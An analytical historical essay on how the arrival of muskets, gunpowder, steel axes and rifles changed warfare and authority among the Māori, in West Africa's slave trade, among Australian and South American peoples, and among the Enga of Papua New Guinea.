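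Ballara is most convincing about motives. Hongi named his muskets after past Ngāpuhi defeats, and he almost never occupied the land of people he had beaten, so conquest was probably not his aim. Old grievances explain well whom he attacked, but not why so many were settled in the same few years. Ngāpuhi had wanted revenge on Ngāti Whātua since Moremonui, but did not win a decisive victory over them until 1825, when Ngāpuhi had many guns. Ballara herself writes in her biography of Hongi that his purchases in 1821 set off an arms race and a "spiral of war, trade and more war". Her two positions are compatible if muskets made one side expect to win, and so led to wars over old quarrels, many of which might otherwise have stayed unsettled for another generation.

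The potato cannot be the whole explanation either, because Ngāpuhi had grown it since the 1790s, more than twenty years before their great campaigns. It probably mattered much more once they also had iron tools, captives to work the fields and foreign crews to buy the crop. Belich's explanation, which combines muskets and potatoes, therefore fits the dates better than either does alone. It is impossible to say how much each contributed, because the same tribe led in both.

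The dates also fit the idea that a temporary lead in weapons causes war. The major northern campaigns took place between 1818 and the mid-1820s, when Ngāpuhi had many muskets and their rivals were starting to buy them. Te Hinaki, the chief who paid 50 spars for one musket, was buying arms because he feared Hongi. The two men met on friendly terms in Sydney in 1821, and Hongi attacked him later that year.

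Hongi's actions after his victories fit less well with a war to stop a rival from growing stronger. After Mātakitaki, Ngāpuhi released several high-ranking women, and Hongi's niece married Te Wherowhero's brother. This left Waikato free to arm, and within six years they were attacking in the north. Hongi seems to have used his lead in muskets because it made revenge easy, and there is little sign that he was trying to prevent his rivals from catching up. If so, his campaigns are weak evidence for the commitment problem, even though their timing fits that theory.

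Kāwhia is a more promising case. Waikato and Ngāti Toa made peace there several times, but the war kept resuming and ended with one side expelling the other, as one would expect if neither could trust the other's promises. The role of guns is less clear. RNZ describes the Waikato forces who expelled Ngāti Toa as armed with muskets, but also says that gunfire was unfamiliar to the people at Mātakitaki a year later.

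Tribes also had reason to fight for control of the trade itself. Te Rauparaha was drawn to Kāpiti partly because European ships called there. Shortly before his death, Hongi was planning to capture the anchorage at Kororāreka, which was popular with visiting crews. A rival could not safely concede either place. Strategy does not explain all the fighting, however, because tribes also fought for revenge, and one that could not reach its attackers sometimes restored its *mana* by attacking people who had no part in the quarrel.

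### Why the fighting declined

Historians' simplest explanation for why the fighting died down is that everyone eventually had muskets. Urlich concluded that by about 1835 every fighting man across most of the North Island had one. This is plausible, since Hepburn-Roper's shipping records show more than 18,000 muskets going to New Zealand during the 1830s, at least one for every six people. The same records count against the view that more guns simply meant more war, because the fighting died down in the same decade. *In search of an empirical foundation* (2024) argues for using such shipping data across the Pacific, where claims about the effects of the arms trade have often rested on supposition.

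Equality in arms led to retaliation at first. The Waikato attacks on Ngāpuhi and the Ngāi Tahu expeditions both came after the victims of earlier raids had armed themselves. Historians differ on how quickly the fighting declined. NZHistory says large battles became rare within a few years of Hongi's death in 1828, but Keane lists major attacks in most years up to 1836.

Equality in weapons cannot be enough by itself either, because the tribes were equally armed with clubs before 1807 and fought regularly. It can explain why the one-sided campaigns stopped, but something else must have changed for war to become rarer than it had been before the musket. One possibility is the new forts, which made attacking an equally armed tribe more dangerous than it had been when they fought hand to hand.

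Exhaustion is another explanation for the peace. The men who fought were also needed to produce food and trade goods, and NZHistory's *End of the wars* describes tribal economies that could no longer support war on this scale. But a tired people can recover and fight again, so exhaustion explains a pause better than a lasting peace. It also depended on the tribes being evenly matched, because in the early 1820s war had brought Ngāpuhi more labour than it used up. Disease also weakened the tribes and probably added to their exhaustion, but it had spread throughout the wars without stopping them, and by Keane's account it did far more damage in the decades afterwards.

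The effect of Christianity is harder to judge. In *Peace-making in the Musket Wars*, Newman (2022) presents forgiveness as the "circuit-breaker" and disputes the claim that Māori stopped fighting because they were worn out. Some conversions clearly mattered. Wiremu Tāmihana of Ngāti Hauā fought in several battles in the 1820s, became a Christian in the 1830s and then worked to end feuds. In 1834 Piripi Taumata-a-Kura of Ngāti Porou imposed rules of war that banned cannibalism and the killing of wounded prisoners. These rules would have made battles less deadly even if they did not prevent them.

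However, missionaries had been in the Bay of Islands since 1814, and warring chiefs had ignored them for most of that time. They gained influence in the 1830s, when quick victories no longer seemed possible and leaders wanted a way to make peace without losing face. This suggests that the spread of muskets created the demand for peace and that Christianity helped to meet it by giving people an honourable reason to leave a death unavenged. Because guns and conversions spread in the same decade, we cannot tell from the dates alone how long the peace would have lasted without the new religion. Comparing districts that armed early but converted late would be a better test.

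After 1840, when Britain and many Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, there were also outsiders with some authority to intervene. In 1845 a war party from Ngāti Tūwharetoa marched on a fort in South Taranaki. An Anglican bishop and a British army major talked both sides out of fighting, and the attackers fired their muskets into the air and went home.

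## Weapons paid for with captives: guns and the Atlantic slave trade

Māori bought most of their muskets with potatoes, pigs and flax. On the coast of West Africa in the eighteenth century, European traders mainly wanted captives, whom they shipped to plantations in the Americas. Many historians have suspected that this way of paying for weapons fed on itself. In the gun-slave cycle, as they call it, African groups sold captives for guns and gunpowder and then used these to take more captives. The loop has four steps:

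1. A European ship sells guns and powder to merchants on the coast, who pay in captives.
2. The merchants sell the weapons on to rulers, warlords and kidnappers inland, who use them to seize people and march them to the coast.
3. Neighbours without guns become easy targets and want guns of their own. Captives are the only thing they can offer that traders want in quantity, so they start raiding too.
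4. Returning ships bring news of a brisk trade, and merchants in Europe load more guns and powder for the next voyage.

In *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, Whatley (2017) traces the idea behind the third step to the economists Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn, who in 1974 described an arms race in which a group had to raid or be raided.

An example shows why the race is hard to stop. Suppose two neighbouring groups each earn 10 a year in peace. If only one raids, it gets 12 and its victim gets 2. If both raid, each gets 5. Whatever its neighbour does, a group does better by raiding (12 instead of 10, or 5 instead of 2), so both raid and both get half of what they had in peace. This happens even though neither group had guns first and the traders offered both the same prices.

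If raiding a peaceful neighbour brought in only 9, a group would raid only when it expected to be raided, so two groups that trusted each other could stay at peace. Gemery and Hogendorn stressed this fear of being raided. The head of the Dutch trading post at Elmina, in what is now Ghana, put more weight on greed, writing in 1730 that European guns had caused "terrible wars" and that the hope of easy profit led people to revive old disputes. If he was right, trust would not have been enough to keep the peace, because each side stood to gain by breaking an agreement even when it was sure the other would keep it.

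### Four versions of the hypothesis

British abolitionists argued that the slave trade caused the wars in which people were captured. The trade's defenders replied that Africans would have fought those wars anyway. Historians have continued the argument, often without separating its different claims. Whatley finds four claims in their work, which differ in what they imply about timing.

| Whatley's name for it | Claim | Expected order of events |
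|---|---|---|
| Guns for slaves in exchange | People who sold captives preferred guns and powder to other goods | Both change hands in the same year |
| Guns for slaves in production | Guns made it easier to capture people and march them to the coast | Powder arrives, then more captives |
| Slaves for guns, derived | Rulers fought for their own political reasons, sold their prisoners and bought guns | More captives, then more powder |
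| Gun-slave cycle | The production and derived versions reinforce each other | Each increase leads to the other |

A preference for guns fits any of the other versions, so it settles little by itself. In the derived version, captives were a by-product of wars that had other causes. If only that version is true, imported weapons did not make war more frequent. King Osei Bonsu of Asante, a powerful state inland from Elmina, gave the best-known statement of this view: "I cannot make war to catch slaves in the Bush ...". He added that if he killed an insolent king in war, he had a right to the man's gold and slaves. A British envoy published these words in 1824, after Britain had turned against the slave trade, so the king had a reason to present his wars this way.

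### How many guns, and who wanted them

European traders sold few guns in West Africa before the late seventeenth century. The matchlock musket worked badly in the tropics, and the Catholic Church forbade selling firearms to non-Christians. Protestant traders ignored the ban. The Dutch were the first to sell guns in large numbers, the English followed, and the Portuguese joined in for fear of losing business. By then the more reliable flintlock was replacing the matchlock.

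Inikori (1977), in *The Import of Firearms into West Africa 1750–1807*, estimated that 283,000 to 394,000 guns a year reached West Africa in that period. David Eltis and Lawrence Jennings put the figure lower, at about 200,000 a year in the 1780s, but this was still ten times their estimate for the 1680s. Richards (1980), in *The Import of Firearms into West Africa in the Eighteenth Century*, thought that the Gold and Slave Coasts, roughly from modern Ghana to western Nigeria, were already importing 180,000 a year by 1730.

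Richards also found that slave prices trebled between 1680 and 1720 while guns became much cheaper. In 1682 the price of a male captive was two Dutch muskets. Dutch records from after 1700 mention rates of 24 to 32 guns per captive, though they do not describe the guns. In Richards's view, these prices allowed large militarised states to grow by exporting slaves.

At the earlier price of two muskets per captive, a group that wanted to arm 500 men had to sell 250 people. At the later price of 24, it had to sell about 21, so one or two successful raids could supply the guns it needed for defence. Powder spoiled quickly in the humid climate and had to be replaced regularly, but it cost much less than the guns had. Fear of armed neighbours is therefore a weaker explanation for raiding that continued year after year, while profit is a stronger one, because each raid earned more.

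There is good evidence that sellers of captives preferred weapons. Inikori found that ivory sellers wanted guns much less than slave sellers did, and that food sellers showed no particular demand for them. Inikori used this to argue against the suggestion that Africans bought guns mainly to protect their crops, because in that case farmers should have wanted them. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, since a merchant who took guns for captives could resell the guns to a farmer or a hunter.

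British merchants also thought they needed weapons to trade. When Parliament banned private exports of gunpowder in 1756, at the start of the Seven Years' War, Liverpool traders protested that the African trade was impossible without it. Loaded ships could not leave the Thames, and the government soon granted exemptions.

### What British trade records show

To find out whether gunpowder imports led to captures or the reverse, Whatley assembled three annual series for 1699 to 1807: the value of gunpowder that Britain exported to Africa, the number of captives that British ships bought there, and the value of all the British goods traded for them. Customs officers valued goods at fixed prices, so changes in value reflect changes in quantity. They did not record guns separately, but gunpowder is in some ways a better measure, because muskets varied greatly in type and lasted for years, and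 all of them needed powder to fire.

By the 1760s, gunpowder made up about a tenth of the value of the goods traded for captives. At the end of the century, gunpowder and guns together made up about a fifth.

Over the whole period the correlation between powder and captives is 0.80, but this proves little, since any two trades that grew over the century would be correlated. Whatley therefore used a vector error correction model. This method first checks whether the series keep a stable relationship in the long run, so that a gap between them tends to close again. It then estimates which series moves in the years after such a gap opens. In simplified form, the part that matters most here is

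growth in captives this year = α × (last year's excess of powder over its long-run level) + (effects of prices and other recent changes) + chance.

If guns helped to produce captives, α should be above zero. Whatley reports three results.

First, gunpowder, captives and the total value of goods kept a stable long-run relationship. In Whatley's preferred version, each 1 percent rise in captives went with about 4.4 percent more powder. Whatley weights the powder figure by Britain's share of trade at the 18 ports where British ships bought most of their captives. This is a sensible precaution, because some African raiders used British powder to take captives whom they sold to the French or Portuguese.

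Second, α is positive but uncertain. The weighted estimate is 0.15, meaning that powder imports 10 percent above their usual level led to about 1.5 percent more captives the following year. If powder had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about one time in twenty (p = 0.053). The unweighted estimate is 0.12, and chance would produce one at least that far from zero about one time in five. Recent increases in powder, which Whatley treats as another possible sign of guns producing captives, had no detectable effect.

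Third, the effect of captives on powder imports is much stronger than the reverse. A 10 percent rise in captives led to roughly 9 percent more powder the next year, and the effect lasted two to three years.

Whatley concludes that the two responses together formed a cycle lasting about five years, in which a 1 percent increase in powder raised slave exports by 50 percent on average. The correct figure is almost certainly about half a percent, because the scale on Whatley's own graph runs only to 1.5 and simpler regressions give a total response of 0.36 to 0.40 over five years. A half-percent increase is still substantial for a good that made up at most a tenth of the cargo.

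Whatley (2018), the journal version under the same title, reaches the same conclusions. The data and code are public (Whatley 2025), so anyone can re-run the estimates.

### Testing whether powder was special

Whatley repeated the analysis 17 times, each time replacing gunpowder with another product, because gunpowder might predict captives only because traders sent more of everything when business was good. If a harmless product predicted captives just as well, the link with gunpowder might not come from its use as a weapon. The table gives the weighted results for some of these products. An estimate at least about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

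| Product | Response of captives the next year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Wrought iron (may include guns) | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Iron and steel | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Glass | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Miscellaneous manufactures | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| "Other" textiles | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Tobacco products | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Salt | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Alcoholic drinks | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Whatley says the result survives these tests, but that overstates the evidence. Most products had no clear effect, and the result for wrought iron fits the hypothesis if customs officers recorded guns under that category. But glass and miscellaneous manufactures predicted captives with more statistical confidence than gunpowder did, even though glass was not used to capture people. Whatley suggests that African bead makers may have used glass as a raw material, which might explain the demand for it but not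 why more captives followed.

Whatley's other check relies on the British arms industry. Powder makers expanded in wartime, then lost their government orders in peacetime and sold their surplus cheaply to Africa. This extra powder arrived for reasons unrelated to African politics, so any later rise in captives should be an effect of the powder. Whatley estimates the response of captives to powder at 0.18 to 0.19, slightly above the main result.

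But peace in Europe also made the sea safer for slave ships and freed sailors to work on them. Whatley chose not to use war itself in this test because war probably reduced the slave trade directly, and the same objection applies to the end of a war. Controlling for the total goods shipped each year reduces this problem but does not remove it.

American demand creates a similar difficulty. If planters wanted more labour, merchants would send more goods of every kind, including powder, and buy more captives. The model partly accounts for this through the price of captives. But excess powder was also followed by a rise in total British goods the next year, about twice as large as the rise in captives. One would expect this if powder exports were only an early sign of an expanding trade.

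The British totals also cannot show who fought whom, or whether anyone fought. Captives came from wars, kidnapping, and tribute that weaker groups gave to stronger ones. Exports could rise without new violence if owners sold people they had already enslaved. People also used powder to hunt elephants and fire salutes at funerals, and a musket fired from behind a wall was a good defence against slavers.

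### What historians make of it

John Thornton, the best-known opponent of the gun-slave hypothesis, points out that slavery and slave markets were widespread in Africa before Europeans arrived. He argues that African states imported guns because they were building larger armies for internal reasons, and that European weapons "did not provoke an increase in warfare". Whatley objects that Thornton makes this causal claim without proof, after correctly warning others that correlation is not proof. Still, Thornton's account would predict the strong response of gunpowder imports to captive exports.

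Philip Curtin found a dramatic rise in gun imports in Senegambia, in the far west, but still concluded that the arms-for-slaves idea did not hold there in the eighteenth century. Joseph Miller called firearms the soul of commerce in the Angolan slave trade, yet thought the cycle was too simple to explain the trade's violence. Paul Lovejoy accepts the link between guns and slaves but explains it by the choices of African rulers and merchants acting in their own interests, and rejects the idea that Europeans planned it. His explanation is compatible with the raid-or-be-raided example, in which each group chooses what is best for itself and the result is bad for both.

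People also raided for slaves without guns, though the wish to own guns could encourage raiding. In the dry grasslands south of the Sahara, armies fought on horseback, and some scholars have proposed a similar cycle of horses and slaves. The state of Futa Jallon, in the highlands of modern Guinea, still had few guns in 1794 but was willing to sell large numbers of captives to get them.

### Asante and its neighbours

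The rise of Asante is one of the best cases for the hypothesis. In the late seventeenth century, the state of Denkyira was expanding inland from the Gold Coast and selling gold and war captives for guns. Several Akan clans formed the Asante confederation to protect themselves. They obtained firearms, cut off Denkyira's supply, and defeated it in 1701. By 1750 Asante claimed most of what is now Ghana, and it controlled its northern territories partly by banning the movement of arms northward.

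The sequence resembles the third step of the cycle, in which a threatened group arms itself and then threatens others. But uneven access to guns explains it at least as well, because each victor had guns that it denied to its enemies. Asante could also pay for guns in gold, so it did not have to take captives to arm itself, and fear of its neighbours cannot fully explain why it sold so many people.

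To the east, Dahomey built a large standing army of musketeers and dominated its coast by 1730. Konadu observes in *Effects of Transatlantic Slaving on Dahomey* that its rise coincided with the growth of the slave trade and a plentiful supply of firearms. Despite these guns, the inland state of Oyo repeatedly reasserted control over Dahomey's foreign affairs throughout the century.

Britain dominated neither coast, so Whatley looks elsewhere for wars that might explain the British figures. The most promising candidate is the Bight of Biafra, in the south-east of modern Nigeria, where slave exports grew very rapidly from about 1740. At about the same time, the Aro, a trading network with access to armed force, were pushing into the densely populated Igbo country, and British guns were arriving through the port of Bonny. G. Ugo Nwokeji's research on Aro violence counts against David Northrup's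 earlier argument that people there used most of these guns for hunting, self-defence and ceremonies, because no states were waging wars. Inikori notes that Bonny imported many guns but never became the centre of a large empire, since most of the guns went on to the Aro.

### Why the terms of payment matter

Access to guns was uneven in all these regions, so none of them shows what would have happened if everyone had been able to buy on equal terms. The raid-or-be-raided example suggests that equal access would not have been enough to prevent raids. A group that pays for weapons with captives, rather than with its own crops or labour, shifts the burden onto the people it raids. Two well-armed states might deter each other from attacking and still raid weaker communities further inland to pay for their powder. Whatley thinks most captives may have come from skirmishes and kidnappings involving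 such communities.

The same reasoning applies to goods that are not weapons. Walter Hawthorne found that coastal people in what is now Guinea-Bissau needed iron for digging tools as well as blades, and took and sold captives to get it. The puzzling results for glass and textiles are a problem for the claim that powder mattered because it made capture easier. They are much less of a problem if payment in captives encouraged raiding, because people would then have raided to buy things they wanted.

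A direct test of whether payment in captives drove the raids would keep the weapons the same and change only the payment. Something close to this happened at Bonny after Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807. British merchants kept selling gunpowder there but increasingly took palm oil in return, and by 1822 powder made up 60 percent of the value of the goods they exchanged for oil. If the terms of payment had been driving the raids, the same powder should have led to fewer of them once oil could pay for it. The test would be imperfect, because ships from other countries continued to buy captives on that coast for decades.

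## How new tools and weapons split communities

Groups rarely go to war unanimously. Elders, young men and women may want different things, and new goods can change whose wishes count. Factional splitting is a change in who holds authority inside a group, as distinct from a power shift between groups. If two clans get the same number of rifles at the same time, neither gains an advantage over the other, but the elders in both may lose their ability to keep young men from fighting.

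Rifles can make truces fail more often by increasing the number of people able to break them, even if nobody becomes more warlike. Suppose that a battle with bows takes a hundred men, and only the elders have the standing to call out the whole clan. If one man with a rifle can carry out an ambush, each of the clan's ten rifle owners can start a war. Say that each has a 5 percent chance of breaking a truce in a given season, whatever the others do. With ten such men on each side, the truce lasts the season with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If only one leader on each side could break it, each with the same 5 percent chance of doing so, it would last with probability 0.95², or about 90 percent.

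How well custom restrains violence depends partly on who controls the weapons. Control over tools can matter too, because people often defer to those they have to borrow from.

### Steel axes in northern Australia

The classic case is the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people of the Cape York Peninsula. The anthropologist Lauriston Sharp worked among them and their neighbours between 1933 and 1935, and published "Steel Axes for Stone Age Australians" in 1952. *Of acts and axes* (Taylor, 1984) sets out his argument in detail. The stone for axe heads came from quarries some 650 km to the south, through a chain of trading partners who took spears in exchange. Only older men had such partners, so they made and owned all the axes. Women and younger men used axes constantly but had to borrow one from an older male relative each time, and each loan reminded both people of their relative rank.

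Missionaries then began giving steel axes to any Yir Yoront they thought deserving. According to Sharp, whose findings Métraux summarises in *The Revolution of the Ax* (1959), women and adolescents now owned axes, and the old men lost prestige and authority. Theft increased, and the large ceremonies at which men had traded for stone became less attractive. Sharp predicted that the Yir Yoront's whole system of belief would collapse, because they traced every kind of object to a clan and its mythical ancestors, and he did not think they could fit so many foreign goods into this scheme.

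The cultural collapse that Sharp predicted did not happen. *Goods and Gods* reports what Taylor found when he went to the settlement at Edward River in 1968. People there could still recite their clans' totems, and they had made up new myths to account for white people and guns. Men still owned the axes, and women had to borrow them. Taylor concluded that Sharp had seen a short-lived disturbance over how to secure a regular supply of European goods. The follow-up isn't a perfect test, because many of the Yir Yoront lived at another mission about 65 km away and most of the people Taylor studied were from neighbouring groups. But Sharp had worked with some of these groups too, and Taylor thought Sharp's prediction applied equally to them.

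Neither man described a war. Women and young people with their own axes could escape the old men's control without fighting, because they no longer had to borrow from them. The missionaries also provided another authority and suppressed the violence that used to follow accusations of sorcery. Alcohol did more damage than axes. When drinking caused trouble at Edward River, people told Taylor, "We don't have the story for that thing", meaning that they had no myth to teach them how to use it. By 1988 he found widespread alcohol abuse and fights that quite often ended in homicide, and he thought tradition had no remedy for either. This fits the premise that new means can arrive faster than rules for using them, although alcohol is not a weapon and the fights were not organised.

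### Steel and war in South America

How people received axes seems to have mattered more than the axes themselves. The ethnographer Allan Holmberg gave steel axes to some of the Siriono of eastern Bolivia, who had no stone tools. The recipients could cut far more wild honey out of hollow trees, so they brewed more mead and held more drinking parties. People who had received no axe used these parties to insult and beat those who had. Families fell out and the band lost its unity. Holmberg had no comparison group that received axes equally, or received none, so he could not separate the effect of the axes from that of the drink or the unequal gifts, although Métraux calls this a controlled experiment.

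The Tupari of Brazil come close to being that comparison. Axes had divided the other people, but the Tupari told another ethnographer that axes had improved relations among them, because everyone could now feed a family and there was no more jealousy over food. They had earned the axes by working for rubber prospectors, but they also brought back diseases that killed a large share of the population.

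People also killed for steel tools. The Chokleng of southern Brazil told a government agent that they had found their first axes in a camp of white men, whom they killed. Jealous members of their own tribe then wounded or killed the new owners, and other tribes attacked to get axes for themselves. Métraux retells this story at third hand, so its details are uncertain, but he gives other examples. The Conibo of the Ucayali River threatened to kill their missionary if he went on giving tools to other groups, because they wanted a monopoly.

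Brian Ferguson made a similar argument about the Yanomami in *Yanomami Warfare* (1995). In his account, villages near a mission or trading post had plenty of axes and machetes, while more distant villages had to get theirs from these villages in exchange for labour, local goods or brides. A village could improve its position by driving off a competitor or moving closer to the source. If Ferguson is right, wars should cluster around changes in the supply of steel, such as when a mission opened.

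Napoleon Chagnon, who began living with the Yanomami in the 1960s, thought that they fought mainly over women and to avenge earlier deaths. He reported in *Science* in 1988 that men who had taken part in a killing had, on average, more wives and children than other men of a similar age. Ferguson objected that the comparison left out men who had died, including killers who were themselves killed in revenge. He also argued that Chagnon had added to the fighting by giving out steel himself. Anthropologists had long given steel in exchange for the right to stay, and Métraux describes axes as the ethnographer's currency.

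Chagnon and Ferguson were partly answering different questions. Chagnon's finding, if correct, might explain why a man would want a reputation for killing, but not why his village attacked in a particular year. Ferguson's theory addresses timing, but a new mission brings more than steel, so a cluster of wars around it could have several explanations. The Chokleng and Conibo cases show that competition for steel could lead to killing in lowland South America, though not how many Yanomami wars it caused.

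### Guns among the Enga

The Enga of highland Papua New Guinea offer better evidence, because researchers counted both their wars and their dead. The Enga numbered 400,000 to 500,000 during the study period, in about 110 tribes. Their wars are mostly between clans of 350 to 1,000 people. In *From Spears to M-16s* (2006), Polly Wiessner, an anthropologist who has studied the Enga since 1985, argues that wars in societies without a central government are largely retaliation, meant to restore a balance of power so that trade and other exchange can resume. She disputes the view, which she attributes to Chagnon among others, that groups in these societies attack when they are stronger and stand to gain.

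The Enga had ways to end wars long before Europeans arrived. From about 1850, after two centuries of upheaval that followed the introduction of the sweet potato, clans began to compensate their enemies with pigs and other valuables. Sinclair Dinnen and Miranda Forsyth, writing for the Lowy Institute in 2026, say that men across the highlands customarily fought on recognised battlefields, under unwritten rules that generally protected women and children. Respected leaders, known as Big Men, could broker peace and organise the payments.

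Australian administrators suppressed fighting among the Enga of Papua New Guinea from the 1950s, but it resumed a few years before independence in 1975. Through the 1980s men still fought with bows and arrows, and casualties were low enough for the anthropologist Polly Wiessner to take her lunch up a hill and watch. According to the University of Utah's *How Tribal Courts Can End War* (2012), the Enga had rejected guns to avoid carnage. In 1990 some hot-headed young men began to use them, to the dismay of most people, and an arms race followed. They got high-powered rifles from businessmen, politicians, the police and the army.

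Wiessner and Pupu (2012), in *Toward peace*, describe how youths aged roughly 17 to 28 took charge of war between clans. Ambushes and raids replaced pitched battles. Clans hired gunmen who had no kin on either side, called "hiremen" or, after the films, "Rambos". When one elder tried to settle a conflict in the old way, young men with rifles told him, "Get out of here, old man. Your day has come and gone." Dinnen and Forsyth cite research which found that by 2005 the few young men who owned guns were deciding whether a clan would fight. In a discussion paper, Wiessner describes the change as a reversal of the power hierarchy between older men and youths.

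Guns were one of several causes. Pacific Standard's *The Wars That Really Ended All Wars* notes that they arrived together with a population bulge of young, uneducated men. The elders had already lost some of their standing. The Tee, a huge exchange of pigs that had once linked some 60,000 people and given many of them a reason to keep the peace, last took place on a grand scale in 1978–79. Young men might have challenged their elders anyway, but with bows they would have found it much harder to fight a war without the elders.

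### More wars, but fewer deaths in each

Wiessner and Pupu counted 501 wars between 1991 and 2010, which killed 4,816 people. They compared these with historical accounts of 84 earlier wars going back 350 years, as Bower reported in *Science News*. After guns arrived, deaths per war rose to about five times the pre-colonial average, then fell.

| Period | Mean deaths per war | Wars (rough estimate) | Deaths (rough estimate) |
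|---|---|---|---|
| Before colonial rule | 3.7 | – | – |
| 1991–95 | 19 | 40 | 760 |
| 1996–2000 | 17 | 80 | 1,350 |
| 2001–05 | 10 | 160 | 1,600 |
| 2006–10 | 5 | 220 | 1,100 |

The last two columns are a reconstruction. Dinnen and Forsyth cite an estimate that armed conflict in Enga nearly doubled every five years from 1991 to 2005. If *N* is the number of wars in 1991–95 and the number doubled exactly, the first three periods had *N*, 2*N* and 4*N* wars, and the last had 501 − 7*N*. The deaths must then satisfy

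19*N* + 17(2*N*) + 10(4*N*) + 5(501 − 7*N*) = 4,816,

which gives *N* ≈ 40. If the number grew by 80 percent each time instead of doubling, the estimates become about 45, 80, 145 and 230, and the pattern is the same.

By these estimates, total deaths kept rising for a decade after deaths per war began to fall, because wars were becoming much more common. Total deaths fell only in 2006–10, even though that period had the most wars. The University of Utah also reports that the number of wars increased until about 2009. Wiessner and Pupu write that the frequency of war declined radically too, but they can only mean the very end of the period, 2010 and 2011, when they found few wars. So when they published, deaths per war had been falling for much longer than the number of wars had.

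Some of the increase in the number of wars may come from how they were counted. Wiessner counted a war as over when the two sides reached a peace agreement. If two clans fight, settle after a week and fight again the next year, that counts as two wars, while a two-year feud without a settlement counts as one. Better peacemaking could therefore raise the number of wars counted while reducing the amount of fighting.

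The pre-colonial average is also an uncertain baseline because it comes from accounts passed down over generations. If clans were smaller then, part of the rise in deaths occurred because more people were at risk. A comparison with the bow-and-arrow wars of the 1980s would better isolate the effect of guns.

The wars of 1991–2010 killed about 0.05 percent of the Enga population a year. The usual estimate for the Musket Wars implies a rate about ten times as high, though it includes deaths from hunger and disease.

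### How the village courts worked

The courts that helped reduce the killing existed before the guns arrived. A 1974 law set up village courts, where local leaders with little legal training apply custom. In 1982 a special branch of these courts began arbitrating wars between clans. For years after 1990, armed young men ignored the courts. This changed from about 2005, when people were tired of war and asked elders to use the courts to stop it.

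Magistrates, who by then had mobile phones and vehicles, would try to reach a conflict early. They would send a quarter of the combatants home to "drink Coca-Cola", a modern version of an old custom in which men chewed sugar cane as they made peace. The court then worked out what each side owed for the dead and the damage, usually in pigs. It focused on local politics and how the clans would live together afterwards, rather than on punishing individuals.

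Compensation can restore limits on fighting because a clan that has lost a man has to show that it is strong enough to defend itself. A large public payment can show this without another killing. The system works best when losses are small and roughly equal. If one side has lost four men and the other three, the difference may be affordable, but an ambush that kills fifteen can leave a debt that no clan can pay. Stopping a war early therefore saves lives and keeps a settlement possible. Between 1991–95 and 2006–10, the share of wars that killed only one to five people rose from 23 to 74 percent, while the share that killed more than fifty fell from 9 to 1 percent.

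Only about 10 percent of cases in the state's District Courts ended in a fine or jail. Judges dismissed the others when witnesses failed to appear, or the parties took them to the intertribal courts. There, 98 percent ended in a compensation order, a mediated settlement or an agreement to negotiate. This figure is impressive, but compensation may not be paid after a court orders it, and payment does not guarantee peace.

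Wiessner gives three reasons for the change: economic exhaustion, the courts, and Christianity, which most Enga profess and which gave them an ideology of peace. Churches had not stopped the wars earlier, so, as among the Māori, religion seems to have helped most once people already wanted peace. Exhaustion probably explains why the Enga turned to the courts. But it doesn't explain the pattern of fighting very well, because exhausted people should start fewer wars, and the Enga apparently kept starting more of them while ending them sooner. That pattern fits better with an improvement in the means of stopping wars.

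The study revived an argument about whether societies can keep the peace without a strong state. Wiessner thinks her evidence counts against the psychologist Steven Pinker, who holds that societies without states were violent and had little means to control the violence. Pinker replied that homegrown peacemaking could not maintain order in a complex society, and that even at their most peaceful the Enga had homicide rates several times those of Western countries. The Enga record does not settle the argument, because the courts drew their members and methods from custom but their legal standing from the state. Wiessner (2019) later proposed in *Collective Action for War and for Peace* that conflicts of interest within a group lead people to create new rules and institutions, for war as well as for peace. On that view, the young men's revolt and the revival of the courts were part of the same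 process.

### What has happened since 2010

Wiessner and Pupu warned in 2012 that the peace might not last. They worried about the growing number of discontented youths and about disputes over mining and other resources. They also thought that, as clans grew, people would be less willing to pay compensation for relatives they hardly knew.

The most serious later war started in November 2021, when men from one alliance of tribes allegedly killed a member of another over land in the Tsak Valley. According to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), retaliatory raids drew in more tribes, and at least 60 people had died by the end of August 2023. The two alliances signed a ceasefire that September. In February 2024 one tribe, the Ambulin, heard that the other alliance was planning an attack and ambushed its fighters first, near the village of Akom. BenarNews' *Papua New Guinea tribal conflict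 kills at least 26 in highlands province* reported that police had recovered 26 bodies, including those of hired gunmen. UCDP later put the dead at 60 to 70. The Los Angeles Times' *Tribal violence in Papua New Guinea kills dozens of combatants and bystanders* (2024) quotes Akom's leader as saying that the ambushed men had been on their way to avenge a woman from an allied village.

This one ambush killed more people than 99 percent of the wars of 2006–10. Part of the reason may be a further change in who decides. Dinnen and Forsyth report that politicians, businessmen and other wealthy people, many of them in distant cities, now pay for much of the ammunition and many of the gunmen, especially around elections. People in the highlands say that a fight "has a father", meaning the person who finances it. Compensation does less to restrain such people, because a hired gunman has no kin in the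 dispute and the person paying him does not live next to the enemy.

The alliances agreed to another ceasefire in March 2024, which did not require fighters to surrender their guns, and signed peace accords in July. Fighting broke out again in August 2025. That month the Papua New Guinea Disaster Management Team (2025) confirmed five deaths in the Tsak Valley. In another part of the province, attackers wounded at least twelve people at a funeral gathering, and up to four villages burned down. Kipongi, Forsyth and Dinnen (2025), in *Slow peacebuilding to prevent the outbreak of fighting following peace*, blame the renewed fighting on the lack of continued peacebuilding after the accords. Each side tests an agreement with small breaches, they argue, and it can collapse unless someone both sides trust responds quickly. Church leaders and village magistrates could do this, but they had no steady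 money even for transport and phones.

The state then became more involved. On 17 October 2025, in *Re Tribal Fighting in Wapenamanda*, a National Court judge ordered an unconditional ceasefire in the district on the court's own initiative. He was still reviewing the peace agreement at the end of November. On 2 January 2026 police raided two places in the Tsak Valley before dawn to seize rifles that they said men were hiring out for tribal wars. Five people died. Police said someone had fired on them first, but residents accused them of excessive force, particularly over the deaths of two women. A clansman interviewed in *PNG's lethal Tsak Valley raid and deeper crisis over guns, policing, trust* (Waide, 2026) said that many men in the valley kept guns for protection against tribal enemies, and that clans expected their prominent members to contribute weapons.

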